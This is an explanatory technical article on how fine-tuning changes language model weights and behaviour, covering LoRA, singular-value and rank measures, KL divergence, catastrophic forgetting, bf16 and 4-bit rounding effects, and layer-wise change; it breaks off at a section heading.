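# Tracking how language models change under fine-tuning: weight drift, forgetting, and audits after modification

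## What fine-tuning does to a pretrained model

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. Pretraining sets these weights by training the model to predict the next word across trillions of words of general text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further, usually on far less data, adjusting the weights so that it follows instructions, keeps to a company's style or gets better at mathematics. Because both stages change the same weights, training a model on something new can damage what it learned earlier.

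The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, regardless of its earlier training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. The weight update is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place, a step that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

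$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position in the text after layer $\ell$. A vector of this kind, the activations that a layer computes for a given input, is a representation.

The attention term moves information between positions using four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly a position draws on each earlier one, the value matrix selects what information it takes, and the output matrix adds the result back into the running sum. Several sets of these matrices, called attention heads, run in parallel. The feed-forward term, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number in it, and another matrix shrinks it back. Many newer models add a third MLP matrix as a gate. Small normalization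 layers keep the vectors at a steady scale. After the last layer, the output head turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute for AI published its Olmo 3 models with checkpoints from every stage, which makes the usual order of training easy to follow. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics and code, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. This produced Olmo 3 Base. Post-training then consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-weight Think model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

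Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on fixed example answers that people or another model wrote. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to each token given the ones before it. In plain words, training raises the probability of every token in the example, whether or not that token had anything to do with the answer being good.

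In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The scorer may be a short program that compares the final number with the correct one. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an account of the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, splits the work into a generator that produces answers and a trainer that updates the weights on them. The update has nearly the same form as in SFT, except that each answer $y$ comes from the model and its reward $R(y)$ multiplies its contribution:

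$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, R(y)\Big]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the stage between these two in Olmo 3, trains the model to prefer the better of two candidate answers.

Training is on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, sorts the whole field by this distinction. A method's name doesn't determine which kind it is, since SFT can use answers that the model itself wrote.

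The order of stages varies, which can mislead anyone comparing checkpoints. Olmo 3 RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to RL. Olmo 3 Instruct, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, starts from a checkpoint already trained with SFT for the Think model. Subtracting the weights of Olmo 3 Base from those of Olmo 3 Instruct therefore gives the combined change from four stages, not the effect of instruction tuning alone.

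### LoRA, singular values and KL divergence

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is a small number that the developer picks, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Take a 3×3 matrix with $r = \alpha = 1$, and suppose that training arrives at the values on the left:

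$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.2 & 0.3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0.3\\0.2&0.4&0.6\\-0.1&-0.2&-0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

Six trained numbers have changed nine weights, but every row of the update is a multiple of the same row. The reduction is greater for larger matrices. A 4,096×4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from an exact copy of the base model. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and ship an ordinary-looking weight file with no separate adapter.

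Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. It writes $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the strengths, or singular values, in descending order. Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1, 1)$ comes out as $(3, 3)$, three times as long, while $(1, -1)$ comes out unchanged. So the singular values are 3 and 1, and $(1, 1)$ is the principal direction, the one with the largest singular value.

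Adding 0.1 to all four weights raises the larger singular value to 3.2 and leaves the smaller at 1. Adding 0.1 to the two 2s and subtracting 0.1 from the two 1s instead leaves the larger at 3 and raises the smaller to 1.2. Both updates change every weight by 0.1, up or down, so neither the number of changed weights nor the total size of the change distinguishes them.

KL divergence compares outputs instead of weights. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

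$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose the base model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With the fine-tuned model as $P$, the KL divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. With the base model as $P$, it is about 0.51. A KL figure means little unless its author states which model was $P$ and which prompts were used.

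Developers also use KL divergence during RL to limit how far the model drifts from a reference, usually the checkpoint it started from, by adding a small penalty for drift. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later training stages of a small OLMo 2 model, weights this penalty at 0.01. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used a weight of 0.001 for one set of mathematics problems and no penalty for another.

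### Weights, representations and behavior

Weights, representations and behavior can change by very different amounts in the same training run, so how much one changes does not reliably indicate how much the others do.

A network's weights can change a lot without changing its output. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 1 and then by 6, and a network's weights allow endless substitutions of this kind. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of equivalent weights for two-layer linear networks. When they moved the weights randomly within that set, the output stayed the same but the hidden representations changed, and a linear decoder fitted to the starting representation soon stopped working. In a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden activations into a picture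 of two elephants without changing any predicted class on the training set. Transformers also have different sets of weights that produce the same output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that attention heads can be reordered, and that the query and key matrices can be transformed in ways that cancel out.

These results show what is possible, but not what usually happens. Braun and colleagues leave open how training would reach any particular solution, and there is no obvious reason a short fine-tune from a fixed checkpoint would reshuffle the model's neurons. They also found that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less representational freedom. So a large weight update is a reason to examine the model's behavior, but it can't replace that examination.

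A very small intervention can also change behavior a lot. Morris and colleagues used RL to train just 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, and report that its score on the grade-school problems of the GSM8K benchmark rose from 76% to 91%. That gain is uncertain because their results table lists the untrained model at 88.2%. The gain on harder problems is more convincing. In the same table, the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 when all 7.6 billion weights were trained. Fixed random matrices spread the 13 numbers over weight matrices throughout the network, so training them changes more than 13 weights, and the number of trained parameters does not measure the share of weights that moved.

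Post-training can change how well a model's answers reflect what it represents internally. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, separated the two kinds of text well in every model, but the models' own answers mostly did not. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of those answers by 0.34 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance. When the task was to judge whether negated statements are true, several base models answered badly even though probes could read the truth almost perfectly from the base models' activations, and post-training corrected their answers.

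On authorship, a classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes. The information was therefore available in the text itself, and finding it in the activations is not evidence that the models had a concept of authorship. Rewording the prompt also moved individual comparisons by 0.30 on average, nearly as much as post-training did. Still, the answers alone would have wrongly suggested that the later models carried less information about the texts.

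Similar representations don't guarantee similar function either. In *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026), researchers deleted 40% of the weights in image-recognition transformers. A common similarity score for representations, on which 1 means the same geometry, stayed above 0.7, but accuracy along the straight line between the old and new weights dropped by more than 40%. The experiment involved deletion rather than fine-tuning, and accuracy partway between two models is an indirect measure of what either one does. Still, the result is a reason for caution about treating a similarity score of 0.7 as evidence that two models function alike.

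### Catastrophic forgetting

The fear that new training wipes out old learning goes back to small neural networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network the 17 sums that involve a one, such as 1+1 and 9+1, until it got all of them right. Then they taught it the sums that involve a two. As Robert French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to 1% within five more. After 15 rounds the network got none right. Roger Ratcliff reported similar collapses in 1990. In comparable human experiments, forgetting was gradual. The term "catastrophic forgetting" came to mean a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new.

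French traced catastrophic forgetting to the way these networks store everything in one shared set of weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalize from one example to another, but it also means that a change made for one example disturbs the rest. Two findings in his review matter for language models. Some networks that seemed to have lost everything relearned it very quickly, so a failed test did not prove that the knowledge was gone, though in other cases it was. And in domains with a lot of internal regularity, networks that had first trained on random samples from the domain no longer forgot catastrophically, an early hint that pretraining protects against forgetting.

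The underlying conflict is the stability–plasticity dilemma. A network's weights must be able to change for it to keep learning new things (plasticity), but must stay fixed for it to retain what it has learned (stability). *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) showed failures of both kinds on a series of digit-recognition tasks. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old task. Restricting changes to every weight equally preserved much of the old task but left the network unable to learn the new one properly. The paper's remedy, elastic weight consolidation, restricts changes to each weight according to its estimated importance for earlier tasks, which let the network learn new tasks while retaining old ones.

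On sequences of ten Atari games, ordinary training never got a combined score above 1 out of 10, because learning each new game displaced the last. The new method learned several games but did not match ten separate networks. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting on digit tasks and slightly slower learning of new tasks.

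In one of their 2016 experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly over all of them. Noise confined to directions they had estimated to be irrelevant should have had no effect, but it did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared the important weights. The effect of a weight update therefore depends on which weights it changes, and estimates of which ones are safe to change can be overconfident.

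Braun and colleagues object that the dilemma holds for single weights but not necessarily for a whole network, since many weight settings compute the same function. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on the same fact when they expect a good solution for the new task to lie close to the old one. Researchers have to measure whether a given fine-tuning run finds such a solution.

### The questions to ask of a fine-tuned model

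Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open chat model on its own discharge letters, and the model gets better at writing them. Whoever is responsible for the model now has to find out how far its weights and outputs have moved from the base model's, and in which layers, matrices and directions the change occurred.

The letters don't show whether the model has lost other abilities, such as doing arithmetic, using Spanish or refusing dangerous requests. The only way to know is to test the base and fine-tuned models on the same material from outside the new task. If a score has dropped, a different prompt or a few training examples might restore the ability, which is useful for arithmetic but a problem if someone had removed the ability on purpose. The hospital also has to decide what to test again, because any safety results it inherited describe the base model rather than the fine-tuned one.

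## Measuring how far the weights have moved

Subtracting one set of weights from another takes a few lines of code. It is harder to choose the right two files and to reduce billions of differences to a few numbers that others can compare with their own.

### From two checkpoints to one update

Anyone measuring an update should save the exact base checkpoint before training, because a model's name doesn't reliably identify the checkpoint it was trained from. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, checked this with the cosine similarity between two models' weights, which is close to 1 for closely related models and about 0 for unrelated ones. Seven pairs of base and instruct models scored 0.99 or more, but the public SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B scored 0.00 against the main release of its supposed base model. Its real parent was probably a checkpoint on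 a separate branch of the release, which scored 0.995. One common measure of rank would not have revealed the mistake, because it gave almost the same value for the difference between the two unrelated models as for the real update.

The two files then need the same number format. Training software often keeps weights in fp32 (32 bits per number), while most released models use bfloat16 (bf16, 16 bits per number) and some use 8 or 4 bits. If the base is in fp32 and the fine-tuned model is in bf16, rounding alone makes nearly every weight look changed, so the base should be rounded to bf16 first. A 4-bit file stores small codes and separate scaling factors, which are multiplied together to recover the weights. If a LoRA adapter will ship inside the weight file, it should be merged and the result rounded to the release format before measuring, because users will run the rounded weights.

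The subtraction $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$ should be done in fp32, one matrix at a time. The results should go in a table with a row for each layer and a column for each type of attention and MLP matrix. Embeddings, the output head and normalization layers need separate entries. Normalization layers hold so few weights that a total over all weights would hide any difference in how much they changed. For example, normalization layers barely changed in the RL runs that Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*.

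### Size and direction

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the overall size of an update. Dividing it by the norm of the original matrix gives the relative size.

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F}$$

Adding 0.1 to all four weights of the earlier matrix, which has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, gives an update of norm 0.2. The matrix has norm 3.16, so $\rho$ is 6.3%. Altaf found updates of 1% to 13% for the seven base and instruct pairs. In OLMo 2 1B, the SFT stage moved the weights by 9.8%, and the preference and RL stages moved them by less than 0.5% each.

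The relative size of an update does not show how it affected the model. Altaf added random noise to every attention and MLP matrix of the Qwen3-0.6B base model, matching the size of the real post-training update in each matrix. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the instruct model produced by the real update scored 64.5%.

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores size:

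$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\|A\|_F \, \|B\|_F}$$

Cosine similarity between two full sets of weights is a good test of whether one model was derived from the other, but a poor measure of drift. An update orthogonal to the original weights, with a tenth of their norm, still leaves the cosine at 0.995. Cosine similarity between two updates from the same base is more informative, because it shows whether two training runs moved the weights in the same direction.

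### Rank

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions it uses. LoRA caps this number at $r$. A full fine-tune has no cap, and its update almost always has full rank because even slight noise in every direction is enough. Researchers therefore use measures that give less weight to very small components, but these can give very different values for the same matrix.

Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples and calculated five of these measures for the update. As a noise baseline, he also calculated them for the difference between two random initializations of the same model. In the table, $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of $\Delta W$, and $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ is the $i$-th singular direction's share of the squared norm, often called its energy. Values are percentages of the maximum possible rank.

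| Measure | Formula | Update | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of $\sigma_i \ge 0.01\,\sigma_1$ | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i)$, with $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| 90% energy rank | smallest $k$ with $p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge 0.9$ | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | $1 / \sum_i p_i^2$ | 38.1% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | $1 / p_1$ | 9.7% | 43.6% |

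The update's threshold count is similar to that of noise, but by stable rank the update is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. For example, if one of 100 directions has singular value 10 and the rest have 1, the threshold count is 100, while the stable rank is 199/100, or about 2.

A reported rank therefore needs to be compared with the value for a random matrix of the same shape. For stable rank, that value is close to $mn/(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2$ for an $m \times n$ matrix, which is a quarter of the maximum if the matrix is square. Mukherjee and colleagues report that RL and preference-training updates reach 99.2% to 99.8% of full rank. Without the random-matrix value, readers can't tell from that figure whether the updates were spread across many directions or had a few dominant ones.

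A stable rank lower than that of noise is evidence that an update has a few strong directions, but not that the model learned anything useful. In Altaf's experiments, the most concentrated update came from training on text with scrambled word order, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies.

### Singular values and angles

Rank describes the update alone. Comparing the singular values of the whole matrix before and after training shows whether the update strengthened or weakened the base model's own directions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, summarize the change as

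$$\text{NSS} = \frac{\|\sigma(W_1) - \sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2}$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the list of singular values. This one number can hide where the change occurred. The two small updates to the 2×2 matrix in the previous section both give a shift of 6.3%, although one raised only the larger singular value and the other only the smaller. The ratios $\sigma_i(W_1)/\sigma_i(W_0)$ tell them apart, at 1.07 and 1 for one update and 1 and 1.2 for the other.

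Statistics of the whole matrix also respond weakly to small updates. In Altaf's experiment with random noise, the effective rank of the full matrices changed by 0.5% when noise ruined the model and by 0.13% when post-training improved it. A nearly unchanged effective rank therefore doesn't support the conclusion an earlier study drew from it, that post-training is superficial, though the noise result doesn't show that post-training is deep.

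Singular values can also stay fixed while the directions turn. To measure turning, compute the SVD of both matrices, keep the first $k$ columns of each $U$, multiply one set by the other and take the singular values of the product:

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\!\left(U_{0,k}^\top U_{1,k}\right)$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two leading subspaces. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) explains that an angle of 0° means training preserved a direction, and an angle near 90° means the direction left the original subspace. Repeating the steps with $V$ gives the angles for the input side.

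A poor choice of $k$ can make the angles misleading. If $k$ covers every direction of a square matrix, the two subspaces are identical and every angle is 0°, whatever the training did. Near-ties between singular values can instead produce a large angle from a small change. For example, in a matrix with 1.01 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, replacing each zero with 0.01 changes the matrix by only 1% but turns its principal direction by 32°. With 2 and 1 on the diagonal, the same replacement turns it by 0.6°. So a large angle means little unless there is a clear gap after the $k$-th singular value.

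Researchers can also measure the angles between two weight updates. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) did this for the ten leading output directions in 144 attention matrices. The median smallest angle ranged from 6.7° between SFT and the most similar method to 54.6° between SFT and DPO. Such comparisons need a repeated run as a baseline. Altaf measured the overlap between leading subspaces on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.02 to 0.04. Two runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same kind of data, with different random seeds and samples, scored only 0.26 to 0.32.

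### Counting changed weights in bfloat16

Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value did not change:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changed weights}}{n}$$

This looks like the simplest measure of all, but it depends heavily on the number format. A bf16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the distance between neighboring values near a weight $w$ as

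$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

Near 0.02, adjacent bfloat16 values are $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, apart. If training adds 0.00001 to a weight there, the result is much less than halfway to the next value, so the stored weight rounds back to its old value.

Adjacent bf16 values near 0.0005 are $2^{-18}$, or about 0.0000038, apart. A weight that moves by two steps changes by 0.0000076, which is 1.5% of its value, and the file records it. But Mukherjee and colleagues compared bf16 values with an absolute tolerance of 0.00001, so they would have counted this weight as unchanged.

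For any weight smaller than about 0.002, one bf16 step is less than the tolerance of 0.00001, so the tolerance hides at least some real changes. Between two bf16 files, it can overstate sparsity but not understate it. A looser tolerance hides more changes. Mukherjee and colleagues compared a fully trained model with one in which they had trained only a selected subset of weights. The two models matched on 94.0% of weights in one experiment and 90.5% in another. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the match rose to 100% in both, but that tolerance ignores a one-step difference in any weight below about 0.016.

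Zhu and colleagues use a relative test instead. They count a weight as unchanged if

$$|\hat{w} - w| \le 0.001 \, \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|)$$

Apart from numbers too close to zero to matter here, neighboring bf16 values differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so only identical values can pass the relative test's 0.1% limit. In the example near 0.0005, the two-step change is 15 times the limit, so the test detects it. For two bf16 files, the relative test therefore gives the same count as checking whether the stored bits are equal. For fp32 files the counts can differ, because values that changed by up to 0.1% would be counted as unchanged.

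### Master copies and served copies

Even a perfect count describes only the file that someone measured. During training, software commonly keeps an fp32 master copy of the weights and rounds it to bf16 whenever the model has to generate answers. *AuroraRL* (2026) writes the change between two such rounded copies as

$$\Delta^{16}_t = \text{bf16}(W_{t+1}) - \text{bf16}(W_t)$$

which can be zero for a weight whose master value moved. At a learning rate of 0.000003, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a typical step is about that size, while a weight of 0.01 has to move roughly 0.00004 to reach a new bf16 value. That takes more than ten steps in the same direction. The master copy adds up the small steps until they cross the boundary.

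Without a master copy, the small steps are permanently lost. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calculates that a step of 0.00001 cannot change any bf16 weight above about 0.004. Weights above that size make up 88% of the part of one model that produces actions. Altaf mistakenly trained without a master copy in his first round of runs, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. After he switched to fp32 storage, at most about 0.001% stayed the same.

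Gao and Gao compared the master weights with the served bf16 copy during RL on Qwen3-1.7B. Only 0.4% to 0.5% of the served weights changed at each step, and the served copy lagged behind the master by 50 to 150 steps. In some runs the saved master scored 12 to 50 points lower than its served copy, so it matters which one a developer evaluates and publishes.

Rounding only partly explains sparse updates. Zhu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity in RL, but they also found that separate RL runs from the same base model tended to change the same weights.

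### A 4-bit format moved the change to different modules

Coarser formats can change which parts of the network carry an update. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, used LoRA to make Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-weight NVIDIA model, a better coding agent. They deliberately kept the update very small. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which read text by updating a running state, and expert layers, which contain many parallel MLPs. Each token passes through a few of these "experts", along with shared experts that process every token.

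NVIDIA publishes the model in bf16 and in a mixed format that uses 8 bits for the attention and Mamba matrices and 4 bits for the experts. Sandha and colleagues merged one adapter into both releases and measured how much of the update survived:

$$\kappa = \frac{\|W' - W\|_F}{\|\text{trained update}\|_F}$$

where $W'$ is the rounded weight that users run. Squaring the norms they report gives each module group's share of the change.

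| Module group | Share of trained update | Share of served change, bf16 | Share of served change, mixed 8-bit and 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 6% | 6% | 20% |
| Mamba input | 58% | 52% | 80% |
| Shared experts | 36% | 43% | 0% |
| Norm that survived ($\kappa$) | – | 34% | 7% |

The shared experts accounted for 43% of the served change in the bf16 release, but none of their stored 4-bit codes changed in the mixed release. A 4-bit weight has only eight possible magnitudes before scaling, and the gap between neighboring values is between a twelfth and a third of the largest value in the block. Nearly every entry of the update was less than 1% of the distance needed to reach a new code. An auditor who examined the adapter or the bf16 release would have reported an expert update that users of the mixed release never received.

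Rounding also changed the direction of the update. The change in the served weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with the trained update in bf16, and 0.11 to 0.14 in the 8-bit modules.

For their 4-bit release, Sandha and colleagues trained a separate adapter that did not modify the shared experts. It moved the adapted weights about as far as the bf16 version did, with $\rho$ of 0.0035% against 0.0031%, but it gained 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, against 8.4 for bf16. They attribute the smaller gain to where the 4-bit format allowed the weights to change. That is plausible, but the two runs also adapted different modules and used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. The 8.4-point gain is also measured from NVIDIA's published base score, and it falls to 5.8 points when measured from the base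 score in Sandha and colleagues' own runs.

As a control, the researchers trained a standard adapter on the same data for the same number of steps, but without the rounding and other serving arithmetic they had included when training the bf16 release. After merging, the two models matched on $\rho$, $\kappa$ and the cosine between trained and served change, but the control scored 63.5 on Terminal-Bench and the release scored 69.1. The base model scored 63.3.

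### Comparing published figures

Two figures for how much the weights changed often measure different things. A figure for one training step is not comparable with one for a whole run, because small steps accumulate. A figure for an adapter is also not comparable with one for the merged and rounded model.

Differences in tolerance are easy to confuse with differences between models. Zhu and colleagues report that 36% to 92% of weights stayed unchanged in RL, while Mukherjee and colleagues report 68.5% to 96.0%. The absolute tolerance would raise the second range, but the two groups also examined different checkpoints, so the gap between the ranges does not measure the effect of the tolerance.

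The value of $\rho$ also depends on which matrices are counted. Altaf leaves out the embeddings and output head, and Sandha and colleagues count only the modules they adapted, about 4% of the model's weights. If the other weights are of similar size, including them would cut their $\rho$ to about a fifth of its value.

How relative update sizes are averaged across matrices can make an even bigger difference. Suppose one matrix has norm 100 and an update of norm 1, and another has norm 1 and an update of norm 0.5. The relative sizes are 1% and 50%, which average to 25.5%. Dividing the norm of both updates combined by the norm of both matrices combined gives 1.1%.

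A usable report on a weight update should contain at least these items:

- the exact revisions of the base and fine-tuned checkpoints, and the cosine similarity between them
- the number format of each file, whether training kept an fp32 master copy, and whether the figures describe the master or the served weights
- $\rho$ overall and for each layer and matrix type, with a list of the matrices included and the method of pooling
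- the share of exactly unchanged stored weights, with any tolerance stated
- the stable rank of the update, next to the value for a random matrix of the same shape
- the ratios of the leading singular values and the largest principal angle, with $k$ and the gap after the $k$-th singular value
- the same figures for a second run with a different seed, if the report attributes the change to a particular method or dataset

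## Which parts of the network move and which stay put

During fine-tuning, representations usually change most in the last layers, MLP matrices tend to change more than attention matrices, and normalization layers hardly change. Each finding is based on a few studies that measured different parts of different models. The parts that change most are not always responsible for the new behavior.

### Change by depth

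*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the released base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. It tracked representations with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs.

To calculate CKA, run $n$ texts through both models and, at the layer of interest, average the vectors over each text's tokens. This gives one vector per text. Subtract the mean of the $n$ vectors from each one and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $H$. Then $K = HH^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of texts. With $K_b$ from the base model and $K_s$ from the SFT model,

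$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_b K_s)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_b^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_s^2)}}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose a layer computes a single number per text, and the base model gives three texts the values −1, 0 and 1. If the SFT model gives −2, 0 and 2, or 9, 10 and 11, CKA is 1, because the spacing has kept its proportions. If it gives −1, 1 and 0, CKA is 0.25. With longer vectors, CKA also ignores any rotation that applies to all of them. A CKA of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the activations are identical.

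In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The distance between the two models' average vectors, which CKA ignores, was below 1 for most of the network but rose above 12 in the last five layers. Some of that jump may occur because representations are much larger in the last layers of both base and SFT models, and Zhao and colleagues did not normalize for vector length.

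The 1B comparison may be invalid because the list of checkpoints suggests that Zhao and colleagues used the main release of the 1B base model, which Altaf found to be unrelated to the public SFT checkpoint. Independent work still supports the general pattern. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion weights on six datasets. In all four models, representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

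A drop in CKA at the late layers can come from weight changes in earlier layers, so it doesn't show that training changed the late layers most. The representation after layer 60 reflects every weight change in layers 1 to 60, because each layer adds to a running sum. The effect of a change in an early layer can grow through the later layers and become visible only near the end.

Zhao and colleagues also measured weight changes, but in a separate fine-tuning run on another dataset, so their weight and CKA curves describe different updates. In OLMo2-13B, the norm of the weight change was about 0.05 in each of the early layers, rose steadily from the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. This norm covers only the attention matrices (query, key, value and output), not the MLP matrices, which hold most of a layer's weights. It is also not relative to the size of the original matrices.

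They suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and fades toward the early layers. That may be part of the explanation. But AdamW, the usual optimizer for fine-tuning, divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a weaker signal doesn't necessarily produce a smaller step.

### Training only the middle layers

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the stable middle layers are the best ones to train. As one piece of evidence, they swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models. Replacing the first fifth of the layers in the OLMo2-13B base model with their SFT versions lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.001. Replacing the last fifth lowered the score by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. A difference of 0.003 is three questions in a thousand, which is too small to support a ranking of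 the layers.

The training experiment is stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five equal blocks and placed LoRA adapters in only some of them, keeping the number of trained weights roughly constant. These are their scores on GSM8K, with blocks counted from the input:

| Model | All layers | Best choice of blocks | Score of best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | second | 0.375 |
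| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | second to fourth | 0.30 |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | second and third | 0.32 |

Training only the first block gave poor results, with 0.22 for the 13B model and 0.25 for the 32B model. In the 1B model, training only the last block gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 for training all layers.

These results suggest that the two ends of the network are poor places to put an adapter, but they do not identify one best region, because the best block differs between models. The paper describes the best block of the 7B model as "upper-middle", although by its own notation that block covers 20% to 40% of the depth, counted from the input. Choosing the best of several patterns after seeing the scores also inflates the gain. The best 32B score is lower than the best 7B score, so something in the training or scoring probably held the larger model back.

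A finer test contradicts the paper's claim that the whole range from 20% to 80% of the depth works well. Zhao and colleagues divided OLMo2-13B into ten blocks and tested it on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements. The fifth block had the highest accuracy, 0.477. The eighth block, at 70% to 80% of the depth, scored 0.422, below the first block's 0.450.

A layer's stability in ordinary fine-tuning also does not show that it is the best layer to train. It may have stayed stable because other layers changed instead, and it will have to change if it is the only layer trained. Similarly, how much the lower layers move when they are free to change does not show what the model loses when they are frozen.

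### Change by component

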